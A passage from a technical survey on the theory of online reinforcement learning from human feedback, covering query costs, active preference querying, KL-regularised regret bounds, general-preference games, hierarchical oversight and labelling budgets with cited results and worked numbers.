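The total cost is smallest when N = (T/2c)^(2/3), and is then about 1.9 c^(1/3) T^(2/3). For a million rounds and a price of 1 per label, the learner should ask about 6,300 times, at a total cost of about 18,900. Two thirds of that is lost reward and one third is payment for labels. If the price rises eightfold, the learner should ask a quarter as often, and the total cost doubles.

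*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker et al., 2023) proves that no algorithm can achieve worst-case regret of lower order than c^(1/3) T^(2/3), and gives a non-adaptive algorithm that achieves this order.

A rough calculation with two options shows where the exponent comes from. If their rewards differ by Δ, the learner needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better. These reduce its total reward by c each, or c/Δ² in all. If it doesn't make them, it may choose the worse option throughout and lose ΔT. The two losses are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and each is then c^(1/3) T^(2/3). In the example with a million rounds and c = 1, the hardest gap is 0.01, and the learner must either give up 10,000 in reward to make 10,000 observations or risk losing 10,000 by choosing the worse option.

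In an ordinary bandit, observations are free, and each test of the worse option loses only the reward Δ. Finding the better option takes about 1/Δ² tests, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. This equals ΔT when Δ = 1/√T, which gives the familiar √T. A fixed price per label therefore makes the total loss grow faster with T, as well as making it larger.

Flipping a coin to decide when to ask spreads the questions over the whole run. When each query carries a penalty, it makes more sense to ask early, since an early answer can improve more decisions. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that in bandits with fixed reward distributions, the learner loses nothing by asking only during an initial phase and then stopping. If people's standards change after that phase, the result no longer applies, and the learner cannot detect the change.

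### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Deciding by coin flip whether to ask the human wastes some questions on comparisons whose outcome the learner could already predict. APPO, an algorithm by Ji and colleagues, is meant to avoid this by asking only when its uncertainty w about a pair exceeds a threshold Γ.

1. The learner fits the reward weights to the comparisons that people have judged so far.
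2. It draws a reference response at random. For every other response, it adds β times the uncertainty w to the estimated advantage over the reference, and it picks the response with the highest total.
3. If w for this pair is at most Γ, it uses the response without asking and leaves its model unchanged.
4. Otherwise it draws a response from its current policy, asks a person to compare it with the reference, and updates the model and the policy.

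The limit on queries follows from the elliptical potential lemma. The matrix Σ changes only when a person answers, so the lemma applies to the N judged pairs alone, and their squared uncertainties add up to at most 2d log(1 + N/d). If each of them is more than Γ², then

NΓ² ≤ 2d log(1 + N/d).

Since N can't exceed T, the number of queries is at most of order d log T / Γ². Solving the inequality for N gives a bound that doesn't depend on T. With ten features and Γ = 0.1, the learner makes at most about 14,600 queries, whether it runs for a hundred thousand rounds or a billion.

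This argument holds only if the human judges the uncertain pair. In step 4, however, APPO replaces the response that triggered the question with a new one drawn from its policy, and the new pair's uncertainty may be below Γ. The published proof doesn't seem to cover this case. Asking about the original pair would avoid the problem.

The threshold also controls regret. When the learner doesn't ask, the shortfall of its chosen response is at most 2βw, and therefore at most 2βΓ. Ji and colleagues set Γ low enough that 2βΓ is less than the sub-optimality gap Δ. No response has a shortfall strictly between zero and Δ, so the shortfall must be zero, which means the learner chooses the best response whenever it doesn't ask.

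All the regret therefore comes from the N rounds with a question, where it is of order β√(dN). With β of order √d, the threshold Γ has to be of order Δ/√d. Substituting this into the limit on queries gives

N of order d²/Δ², and regret of order d²/Δ,

up to logarithmic factors that don't involve T. With ten features and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 queries and a regret of 1,000 before constants.

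Ji and colleagues leave the random reference response out of their regret. A system needs that response only in rounds when it asks a question, and could withhold it in the others. People would then see random responses in at most d²/Δ² rounds, and regret that counts both responses would also stop growing with T.

### When the gap is tiny

The gap Δ is the smallest non-zero shortfall over all prompts and responses, so a single prompt with two almost equally good answers makes it tiny, though exact ties don't count. With ten features and a gap of 0.01, d²/Δ² is a million, and the theorem allows the learner to ask in each of the first million rounds. With infinitely many prompts, the gaps can come arbitrarily close to zero, in which case Δ is zero and the theorem no longer applies.

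The bound depends on near ties because its proof requires the learner to choose the best answer whenever it doesn't ask the human. This dependence is strange, since choosing the slightly worse of two almost equal answers does little harm.

Setting Γ also requires knowing Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but in a live run each trial uses up rounds and labels. If the estimate of Δ is too high, the learner may stop asking too soon and repeat the same small mistake forever, which gives linear regret. If Γ is zero, the learner asks in every round and its regret is of order d√T.

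An earlier algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues (2023) has a regret bound that takes the smaller of a √T term and a term that depends on the gap Δ, so the bound stays useful when Δ is tiny. But the algorithm's regret and number of queries both grow with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model.

Without an assumption about the gap, the threshold rule loses up to 2βΓ in each silent round. Since N is of order d/Γ², these losses add up to a regret of order dT/√N. Random asking gives the same rate if the original algorithm has a regret of order d√N. The advantage of uncertainty-based asking in these bounds therefore comes from the gap.

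### The trade-off that no rule can beat

PR-LSVI, the algorithm of Wu and Sun, needs no gap because it tolerates small mistakes. To decide whether to ask about two trajectories, it draws two sets of reward weights, θ and θ', from the same noisy distribution it uses for exploration. It then measures how much they disagree about the difference in reward between the trajectories. With z for the difference in features, the rule is to ask when

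average of |z·(θ − θ')| > ε,

where the average is over many such draws.

The quantity inside the bars is normally distributed, and its average absolute value is about 1.13σw, where σ is the scale of the noise. For linear rewards, the rule is therefore equivalent to APPO's threshold on w. Wu and Sun's version needs only random reward models, so it still works when there is no formula for w. Their other algorithm, PbTS, uses the same rule with reward models drawn from its posterior.

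Wu and Sun prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

Regret(T) ≤ εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

N ≤ d⁴γ⁴/ε²,

where γ = √(κ + B²) and B is the largest length the reward weights may have. The term εT√d is the price of staying silent when the disagreement is at most ε. The other two terms come from learning, and only one of them grows with T. The bound on queries looks loose. The counting argument for APPO, applied to this rule, gives about d²γ²/ε².

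Setting ε = T^(−b), for some b between 0 and 1/2, gives regret of order T^(1−b) with T^(2b) queries. These are the options for a million rounds, ignoring all other factors.

| b | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Dividing regret by ten takes a hundred times as many queries. The theorem by Sekhari and colleagues that gave the √T lower bound also shows that this scaling is the best possible. Any algorithm that guarantees an expected regret of order T^(1−b) must make at least order T^(2b) queries on some comparison problem. The intuition is the same as for priced queries. If two responses differ in reward by T^(−b), it takes about T^(2b) comparisons to tell them apart, and a learner that can't may lose T^(−b) in each of T rounds.

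Flipping a coin to decide when to ask also achieves this rate, since with N = T^(2b) its regret of T/√N is exactly T^(1−b). So in the worst case, choosing questions carefully can't improve the exponents, although it may improve the constants. It can help much more on problems that are easier than the worst case, such as those with a clear gap, so some recent theory bounds the number of labels in terms of the particular problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for choosing which pairs to label when training a reward model, and presents it as the first for its version of the problem.

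### Tests on language models

Ji and colleagues tested a practical version of their method, ADPO, in 2024. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats the language model itself as the reward model. A neural network has no simple formula for w, so ADPO looks at the difference between the rewards it predicts for two answers. If the difference is less than 1.5, which means the model is less than 82% sure which answer people prefer, ADPO uses the real label. Otherwise it trains on its own prediction. (The formula printed in the paper has the inequality reversed, but the text and the label counts fit this version.)

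This measure behaves differently from w. If two answers are equally good, w shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the predicted difference stays near zero and keeps triggering questions. If the model's prediction is confident but wrong, ADPO doesn't query the human and trains on the mistake. Ji and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't directly apply to ADPO.

The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 62,000 answer pairs that already had preference labels, so a query meant looking up a stored label. The model's score was its average on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness.

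| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without its own predictions | 38,000 | 58.46 |

ADPO scored 0.35 points higher than DPO with about half the labels. But DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, and the rest of the data added almost nothing to its score. When ADPO skipped the pairs it was confident about instead of training on its own predictions for them, it used more labels than that earlier DPO checkpoint and scored lower. The gain seems to come mainly from training on predicted labels and only slightly, if at all, from choosing better questions.

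The gain is also uneven. ADPO beat DPO by 3.6 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but did worse on three of the other five tests and trailed DPO by about 0.3 points on average across those five. When Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold so that ADPO used only 16,000 labels, the model scored 20.4 on grade-school mathematics, down from 27.9 before any preference training.

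More recent results are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that its pipeline matched or beat static ways of building a preference dataset with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. Its two new selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, the pairs ADPO would leave unlabelled. A predictable comparison gives little new information about rewards, but it can still give the model a clear example of a better and a worse answer. The most informative pairs for estimating a reward may therefore not be the most useful for fine-tuning.

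*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random selection at equal budgets, in a version of DPO that collects fresh answers from the current model. The active method filters first by the model's uncertainty and then by the predicted difference in reward. Random selection was hard to beat. The paper notes that answers from a well-trained current model are already varied and relevant, which leaves active selection less to improve. Comparing active selection with random selection from fresh answers is a harder test than comparing it with static datasets, because it separates the benefit of choosing questions from the benefit of having better answers to ask about.

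### Learning the best action before acting

So far, the person has judged outputs that the learner had already produced, but a person can also name the right action before the learner acts. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that may ask N times which action is best in the current round. One example is a platform that decides whether to flag posts as harmful. The platform can send a limited number of posts to expert reviewers and must decide the rest automatically.

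Regret here is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight. If the learner also sees the losses of all actions after every round, the best possible regret over T rounds with N queries is of order min(√T, T/N). With a million rounds, querying in 1% of them (10,000 queries) reduces this from about 1,000 to about 100.

The explanation is that regret can be negative in a round with a query, because the best action for that round may beat the best fixed action. Let L be the total loss of the best fixed action, and L_min the total loss from choosing the best action in every round. If the learner asks in random rounds, its queries gain about (N/T)(L − L_min) over the comparator. Elsewhere it uses Hedge, a standard algorithm that chooses among n actions at random and favours those with low past losses. With learning rate η, the regret of Hedge is roughly

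(log n)/η + η(L − L_min).

Setting η = N/T makes the gain from the queries cancel the term η(L − L_min), and (T/N) log n remains.

In content moderation, though, the platform usually won't find out whether an unreviewed post was harmful. Russo and colleagues also cover this case, where the learner sees losses only in the rounds when it queries. The best possible regret is then of order min(T/√N, T²/N²). For a million rounds, being told the best action improves the rate only above 10,000 queries. With 100,000 queries, being told the best action reduces regret from about 3,200 to 100.

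These rates assume that the reviewer is always right, and they depend on a weak comparator. If the only actions are to flag a post or leave it up, the best fixed action is to flag every post or to flag none, and any competent reviewer easily beats that. If the comparator were the reviewer's own policy, asking could reduce a round's regret to zero but no lower, so there would be no gain to offset mistakes in other rounds.

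### Judging only short pieces

Asking fewer questions doesn't help if each output is too long for a person to judge. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people can judge only outputs below a certain length. Their learner has two levels. For an essay, a high-level policy chooses the arguments and low-level policies write them out. If an essay has 20 arguments of 200 words each, nobody has to read more than 200 words at a time.

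Suppose people give each piece a numerical score. A low-level policy that only maximised its own score might write an elegant passage from which the essay can't continue well. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for reaching the goal set by the high-level policy, such as making the intended argument, and make it large enough that no amount of style can make up for missing the goal.

With this bonus, the total regret is at most the sum of the regrets on the separate writing tasks, plus a term for coordinating them. Over T essays, the total regret is of order √T. Errors in the pieces add rather than multiply, and nobody has to judge a whole essay. However, the method needs more judgements, with 20 scores per essay.

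Comparisons of short pieces may not be enough, because they can show which of two versions of an argument is better written but not whether the essay should have made a different argument. Yan and Lipton prove that for any deterministic way of learning the high-level policy from such comparisons, there is a problem on which its shortfall does not shrink however many comparisons it collects. This is because comparisons don't reveal absolute rewards.

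People may therefore have to compare outlines as well. Yan and Lipton consider two ways to do this. A person can judge an outline by how well the current low-level policies would carry it out, which requires keeping track of policies that are still changing. Or the person can imagine that every argument is written perfectly, which is easier but introduces a bias while the low-level policies are still poor.

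Asking people to imagine perfect execution is easier than asking them to judge the current policies, but it needs more data. With N_low comparisons of pieces and N_high comparisons of outlines, the final policy's shortfall is of order N_low^(−1/4) + N_high^(−1/2) if people imagine perfect execution, and N_low^(−1/2) + N_high^(−1/2) if they judge the current policies. Ignoring constants, reducing the low-level term to 0.1 takes 10,000 comparisons of pieces in the first case and 100 in the second.

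All these guarantees measure regret against the best two-level policy for a given set of goals. If the goals are bad, the learner can have low regret and still write bad essays. A bandit algorithm can choose among several candidate sets of goals, but it can do no better than the best of them. The theory also treats the value of the whole as the sum of the scores of its pieces, so a harmful program made of harmless-looking functions would get a high score unless someone could tell the program's purpose from reading a single function.

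## Faster rates when the policy is tied to a reference model

The bounds so far measure the learner against the policy that earns the most reward. Developers of language models usually start from a model that already writes well, the reference policy, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. Training without this penalty can damage abilities the model already had, such as mathematical reasoning. With the penalty, total regret can grow like log T instead of √T, but regret is now measured against the best policy under the penalised objective.

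### The penalised objective

For a given prompt, write π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives response y. The learner maximises

J(π) = expected reward under π − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are the same and infinite if π can produce a response that the reference policy never gives. A larger η lets the policy move further from the reference to gain reward. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) say in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that nearly all RLHF for language models uses this objective.

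The best policy has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities. With η = 1, the optimum gives the better one with probability 0.73 and the worse one with probability 0.27.

Regularised regret is the sum of J(π*) − J(π_t) over all rounds. In this example, a learner that gives the worse response 27% of the time has zero regularised regret.

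### Why small errors cost so little

A learner doesn't know the rewards, so it puts its estimates of them into the formula for the optimal policy π*. Kang shows that the loss in a round from using the resulting policy π is exactly (1/η) KL(π ‖ π*).

Take two responses with equal reference probabilities and η = 1. Suppose they are equally good, but the learner believes that the first is better by 0.1. It then gives the first response with probability 0.525 when the optimum is 0.5, and its loss is

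0.525 log(0.525/0.5) + 0.475 log(0.475/0.5) ≈ 0.00125.

If the error is 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.0003. For two responses with equal true rewards, the loss is about η/8 times the square of the error, and smaller if one response is clearly better.

Without the penalty, the learner would always give the response it estimates to be best. If the second response is really better by slightly less than 0.1, an error of 0.1 is enough to reverse the choice. The learner then loses almost 0.1, about eighty times as much as in the penalised case.

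The KL penalty allows faster rates because it adds curvature to the objective. Expected reward alone is linear in the policy's probabilities, so its maximum is at a corner where one response has all the probability, and a small error can send the learner to another corner. The penalty gives the objective a rounded peak, and the loss near that peak grows with the square of the distance from it.

In the √T proof, the loss in round t shrinks like 1/√t. Squaring the error makes the loss shrink like 1/t, so the total over T rounds is about log T. For a million rounds, that is about 14 instead of 2,000.

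### Logarithmic regret

Zhao and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem for contextual bandits. Their learner receives a noisy score for each response instead of a comparison. In every round, their algorithm KL-UCB fits a reward function to past scores by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and uses the result in the formula for the optimum. With high probability, its regret is at most

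4η × the sum over rounds of the expected squared bonus.

For linear rewards, the bonus is β times the uncertainty w from the √T proof. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties, so this proof doesn't need the Cauchy-Schwarz step that introduced the √T. With β² of order d log T, regret is of order ηd²(log T)².

The bonus also has a less obvious purpose. The quadratic bound involves a policy somewhere between the learner's policy and the optimum, and the learner has no data from that policy. But if all the reward estimates are too high, the learner's own policy, for which it has data, gives an upper bound.

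Like the √T proof, the theorem assumes that the true reward is in the learner's model class. Zhao and colleagues expect the result to extend easily to comparisons, but they don't prove this. For episodes of H steps, they prove a similar bound with an extra factor of H², assuming that the model class can also represent the value of each step given any candidate values for the next step.

The paper relates the result to practice, noting that large language models have improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples. The theorem is consistent with this improvement but isn't shown to explain it, because nobody knows how large the theorem's complexity terms would be for a neural network.

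In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how strong the penalty has to be to lower regret. Their learner chooses among K separate responses without features. If η is below √(T/K), KL-UCB has regret of order ηK(log T)². Above that value, the penalty is too weak to help, and regret is of order √(KT log T). Their lower bounds show that no algorithm can do much better in either case.

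Even below the threshold, the logarithmic rate may need many rounds to show a large advantage. With ten responses and η = 5, ignoring constants, the logarithmic formula gives about 9,500 for a million rounds and the other gives about 11,800. For a billion rounds, they give about 21,500 and 455,000.

### Ordinary regret does not fall as fast

A policy can have low regularised regret but high ordinary regret, as Ji and colleagues point out. In the example with rewards 1 and 0, the regularised optimum earns about 0.27 less reward per round than a policy that always gives the better response. Over a million rounds, its ordinary regret is about 269,000.

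Increasing η reduces this loss. The optimum's reward falls short of the best response's by at most (1/η) log(1/π_ref(best)), because a policy that always gave the best response would pay a penalty of exactly that size. But regularised regret itself grows with η. For K separate responses, the two parts of ordinary regret add up to roughly

ηK + T/η,

ignoring logarithms. The sum is smallest at η = √(T/K), where it is of order √(KT). This is the usual rate for a bandit, and it occurs at the same η at which the logarithmic bound stops applying. The penalty therefore doesn't make it easier to find and always give the best response. It lowers regret by replacing that goal with one that tolerates small errors.

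### Exploring without a bonus

Computing a bonus for uncertainty is often impractical with large models. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner does not need one. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and another from the reference policy, and a person compares them. The algorithm then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward.

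Such a greedy learner would explore too little in an ordinary bandit, but the KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner produces each response with at least exp(−η) times its reference probability. With η = 1, that factor is about 37%, so the learner keeps trying every response the reference model would produce.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, regret is of order exp(η) d_E log(NT), where d_E is a version of the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate reward functions. In simulations with six responses and η = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling converged about as fast as optimistic methods, with slightly higher total regret.

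Their regret does not count the response drawn from the reference policy, although a person has to look at it. In the two-response example with η = 1, the reference policy has a regularised regret of 0.12 per round. Counting it would make total regret linear, as it is for the other algorithms that always compare against a fixed policy.

The exponential factor is also a concern, and its reported size varies between papers. Wu and colleagues state their theorems with exp(η), while Ji and colleagues list the Bradley-Terry result with exp(2η). Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, read the result for general preferences as having a factor of exp(9η). At η = 5, these factors are 148, about 22,000 and about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. The last would make the bound uninformative for any realistic number of rounds.

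### When total regret stays bounded

Kang's bounded regret concerns the same kind of greedy training, but without the KL penalty. It counts only the fitted reward's top choice, and Kang calls it temperature-zero regret because a language model sampling at temperature zero always picks its top choice.

Suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0 and the learner estimates them as 0.6 and 0. The ranking is right, so temperature-zero regret is zero. With η = 1 and equal reference probabilities, regularised regret is still about 0.018 per round, because the learner gives the better response with probability 0.65, while the optimal policy gives it with probability 0.73.

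Because the best response beats the rest by a fixed margin, any reward model that ranks the wrong response first predicts people's choices worse than the true model by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a model still fits best after t comparisons falls exponentially in t. The total expected loss therefore stays below a fixed bound, however long the run.

Every reward model in the learner's class must have this margin, including the false ones. The linear class in the √T proof doesn't meet this demanding condition, because it includes a model whose weights are all zero, which gives every response the same reward. The class in Kang's simulation also includes such a model, though Kang presents the simulation only as an illustration.

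The constants can also be enormous. If rewards, measured relative to their average under the reference policy, lie between −B and B, the current policy may be as little as exp(−2ηB) times as likely to give a response as the reference policy is, so informative pairs can be very rare. For comparisons of two responses, the number of rounds before the exponential decline takes effect grows with exp(8ηB), the fourth power of exp(2ηB). With η = 3 and B = 1, this factor is about 26 billion.

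In the simulation, the top choice settled within about 100 rounds, even at η = 3. The bound is therefore very loose for that problem. Kang had searched for a problem in which the best response was always ahead by at least 0.2, and used the 47th candidate, the first that qualified.

### Preferences without a reward

All of these results except one of Wu and colleagues' theorems assume that every response has a reward. A group's preferences may not fit this assumption. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 70% of judgements, because some care most about accuracy, others about brevity and others about tone. No rewards can reproduce these preferences, since A's reward would have to be higher than itself.

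Theorists then treat the problem as a game between two policies. The first tries to maximise

P(π₁ preferred to π₂) − (1/η) KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref),

and the second tries to minimise it. The target is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. Both sides use the same policy there, and it satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η P(y preferred to π*)).

The probability of winning against the equilibrium policy replaces the reward. In the example with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

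The value of the game is one half, so the regret in a round is one half minus the lowest payoff the learner's policy gets against any opponent. A policy that always answers A wins 30% of judgements against one that always answers C, so its regret is at least 0.2 when the penalty is negligible.

Ye and colleagues (2024) analysed this setting with an optimistic algorithm in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. Wu and colleagues calculate that that result implies regret of order √T, and they reduce it to order log T with greedy sampling.

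Lee and colleagues show that the fast rate doesn't depend on the KL divergence. Any strongly convex penalty will do, meaning one that curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Write X for the regret in a round and e for the error in the estimated preferences. The main effect of the error is proportional to e times the distance between the learner's policy and its most damaging opponent. Because of the curvature, that distance is at most of order √(ηX). This gives, up to constants,

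X ≤ e√(ηX) + e²,

which can hold only if X is at most of order (1 + η)e². Regret is again quadratic in the error.

Their bound for greedy sampling is of order ηd⁴(log T)²/C, with no factor exponential in η. It requires a separate exploration policy whose responses cover all d feature directions, and C measures how well they cover the least explored direction. This policy supplies the second response in every comparison, and the regret again excludes that response.

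C is at most 1/d, so with ten features, η = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is at least 13 million before other constants. Lee and colleagues also prove a √T bound for the same algorithm, but it comes to about 3.6 million, so neither bound is informative at this scale. For preferences with a simpler structure, they give another algorithm that explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order √T and depends less on the number of features.

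### Bad responses at the optimum

A learner with low regularised regret approaches the regularised optimum, and that policy still gives some bad responses. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and its reward is lower by 1 than that of every other response. At η = 5, the optimum gives it with probability

0.01 exp(−5) / (0.99 + 0.01 exp(−5)) ≈ 0.00007.

That is about 0.007%, or 68,000 cases in a billion responses. These cases add nothing to regularised regret, however long the system runs.

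A higher η reduces the harm but increases the exponential factors in the bounds. The table assumes B = 1.

| η | Harmful responses per billion | exp(η) | exp(2ηB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700,000 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 68,000 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 460 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 16 | 1 | 8.9 million | 79 trillion |

The two effects are linked because a learner that rarely gives a response also rarely collects evidence about it. As a result, the bounds proved for greedy sampling contain exponential factors. Other proofs avoid these factors. Zhao and colleagues' bound grows only linearly with η, but it relies on scores and a bonus, while Lee and colleagues rely on the separate exploration policy.

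The remaining harm also depends on the scale of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to only a 73% preference. If people rejected the harmful response in 999 out of 1,000 comparisons, the gap would be about 6.9, and at η = 5 the optimal policy would almost never give that response. But B would then be about 7 and exp(2ηB) about 10³⁰. Wu and colleagues' theorem wouldn't apply unless the rewards were rescaled, because it assumes they are between 0 and 1.

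With general preferences, the scale is fixed because a probability of winning can't be below zero. Suppose a harmful response loses every comparison with the others, which are all equally good. Its chance of winning against the equilibrium policy is only one half lower than theirs. If the reference model gives the harmful response 1% of the time, the equilibrium at η = 5 still gives it about 0.08% of the time, or 830,000 times in a billion. People already reject the response unanimously, so their preferences can't push this rate any lower unless η rises.

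A developer could instead deploy only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, as in Kang's definition of regret. That would remove the harmful response if the fitted reward is right. But it would also remove the KL penalty at deployment, and that penalty is supposed to limit the damage when the fitted reward is wrong.

Another option is to filter out the harmful response and keep the proportions of the others unchanged. At η = 5, the filtered policy has a regularised regret of about 0.0000136 per response, because it differs from the optimum. This regret grows linearly, reaching about 13,600 over a billion responses. By this measure the filtered system is worse than the original, although it prevents 68,000 harmful responses.

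## From growth rates to labelling budgets

A developer can pay for only so many judgements. If a person judges every round, T is also the number of judgements, so a bound on average regret translates directly into a budget. For linear rewards with d features, the bandit proof gives total regret of order d√T. Average regret is then at most about d/√T, and bringing it down to a target ε takes

T = (d/ε)² judgements.

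The labelling budget is a million judgements when d = 100 and the target is 0.1, and ten billion when d = 1,000 and the target is 0.01. Rules for skipping questions improve on this rate only when the problem is easier than the worst case.

Nobody knows the right d for a language model. One recent paper, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), computes 512 features for each response from the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. With d = 512, reaching a target of 0.1 takes 26 million judgements.

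The formula also leaves out constants and logarithms, which greatly increase the number of rounds needed. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that κ is about 5, and β in the bandit proof is exactly κ√(d log T). With 100 features, the last line of that proof guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 500 billion rounds, rather than a million.

### Datasets and prices

Each of InstructGPT's roughly 30,000 instances of human feedback was a ranking, which implies several comparisons. Ranking four outputs, for example, gives six pairs, though the six are not independent. Zephyr, an open chatbot model from 2023, learned from the same preference pairs, about 62,000 of them, that Ji and colleagues used to test ADPO. The pairs appear to come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025).

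Some recent datasets are much larger, but people judged only part of them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Language models handled most of the rest, at first guided by human-labelled examples and later without human supervision.

Other datasets of human judgements vary widely in size. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has 10,461 comparisons of text with four annotations each, and about a quarter of the annotations are ties. *HPSv3* (2025) has 1.17 million comparisons of images. In its main dataset, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and training used only pairs on which their agreement gave more than 95% confidence. This filter removes many of the close calls that a learner must get right to achieve very small regret.

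The price of a label depends on the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying about 8 cents per label for people to classify TikTok comments as hate speech or not. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a human-annotated preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70, and *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1 per example.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of a human preference label at $1.30. This is the cost of a 2022 data collection, at least $60,000, divided by its number of samples, and it covers only the annotators' pay. The paper's own AI-generated data cost one to two cents per pair, including the conversation and the label.

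| Source of the price | Price per label | A million labels | Ten billion labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, simple classification | $0.083 | $83,000 | $830 million |
| Liu and colleagues, human preferences | $0.10–0.70 | $100,000–700,000 | $1–7 billion |
| Banerjee and colleagues, human preferences | $1.30 | $1.3 million | $13 billion |
| Banerjee and colleagues, AI preferences | $0.01–0.02 | $10,000–20,000 | $100–200 million |

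A large company could afford a million human judgements. Ten billion would be hard to obtain at any price, because at one minute each they would occupy about 83,000 full-time workers for a year.

AI labels make the larger budgets look affordable, but the true weights θ* in the proof then describe the AI judge's preferences. Low regret means that the learner does well by those preferences, and how well this serves people depends on how closely they match people's own.

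### The cost of a wide reward range

The budgets of a million and ten billion also ignore the link constant κ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of the link function at a reward difference x is 1/(2 + exp(x) + exp(−x)). It is smallest at the largest possible difference. If that difference is H, then, as Wu and Sun calculate,

κ = 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H).

This is about 5 for a range of 1, 150 for a range of 5 and 22,000 for a range of 10.

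Wide ranges are common because H reflects how lopsided preferences can get. If people prefer a correct answer to an obviously wrong one 99.3% of the time, the reward gap is 5, and at 99.995% it is 10. Dividing all the rewards by ten doesn't help, because the gap of 10 would become 1 and the model would predict that people choose the better answer only 73% of the time.

Since regret in the bandit proof is proportional to κ, the number of judgements is proportional to κ². With 100 features and a target of 0.1, the number rises from a million to 23 billion for a range of 5 and about 490 trillion for a range of 10. In Wu and Sun's theorem, κ appears under a square root, so the number of judgements grows only in proportion to κ once κ is large.

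The difficulty comes from comparing good answers with bad ones. Suppose people compare two answers, with rewards of 10 and 9, each against an answer with a reward of 0. The first wins 99.995% of the time and the second 99.988%. By the earlier margin-of-error calculation, telling the two apart takes about 100,000 comparisons of each, whereas 18 are enough if people compare them with each other.

In this example, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to κ, not κ². Nearly unanimous answers vary less, which partly offsets the flatness of the link function. One factor of κ in the simple proof therefore comes from a loose argument, but the other reflects the extra comparisons needed when the questions are poorly chosen.

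### Comparing against better opponents

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to remove the exponential dependence on the reward range for online RLHF. Many algorithms draw the second response in each comparison from the reference policy. Once the learner is much better than the reference, it wins almost every comparison, and its wins no longer show how it could improve.

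Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps replacing the opponent. It works in stages, and in each stage a subroutine called POPO does the following.

1. POPO draws one response from the current policy and one from a fixed opponent, and a person compares them.
2. It updates the policy to fit all the comparisons, with a bonus for policies that might win more often against the opponent.
3. At the end of the stage, it returns a random mixture of the policies it has used, which becomes the opponent for the next stage.

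Chen and colleagues first bound preference regret, which measures the learner's shortfall in its probability of beating the opponent. In round t, it is

P(best response beats opponent) − P(learner's response beats opponent).

Estimating this doesn't require dividing by the slope of the link function, so κ doesn't appear. If the KL penalty is weak enough, total preference regret over T rounds is of order √(dT), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the number of candidate reward functions.

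Low preference regret against a weak opponent can hide a large loss in reward. If the best response has a reward of 10, the learner's has 5 and the opponent's has 0, the learner's preference regret is only 0.007, although it loses half the available reward. Chen and colleagues prove that when the learner's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, the loss in reward is at most 20H times the preference regret, where H is again the reward range.

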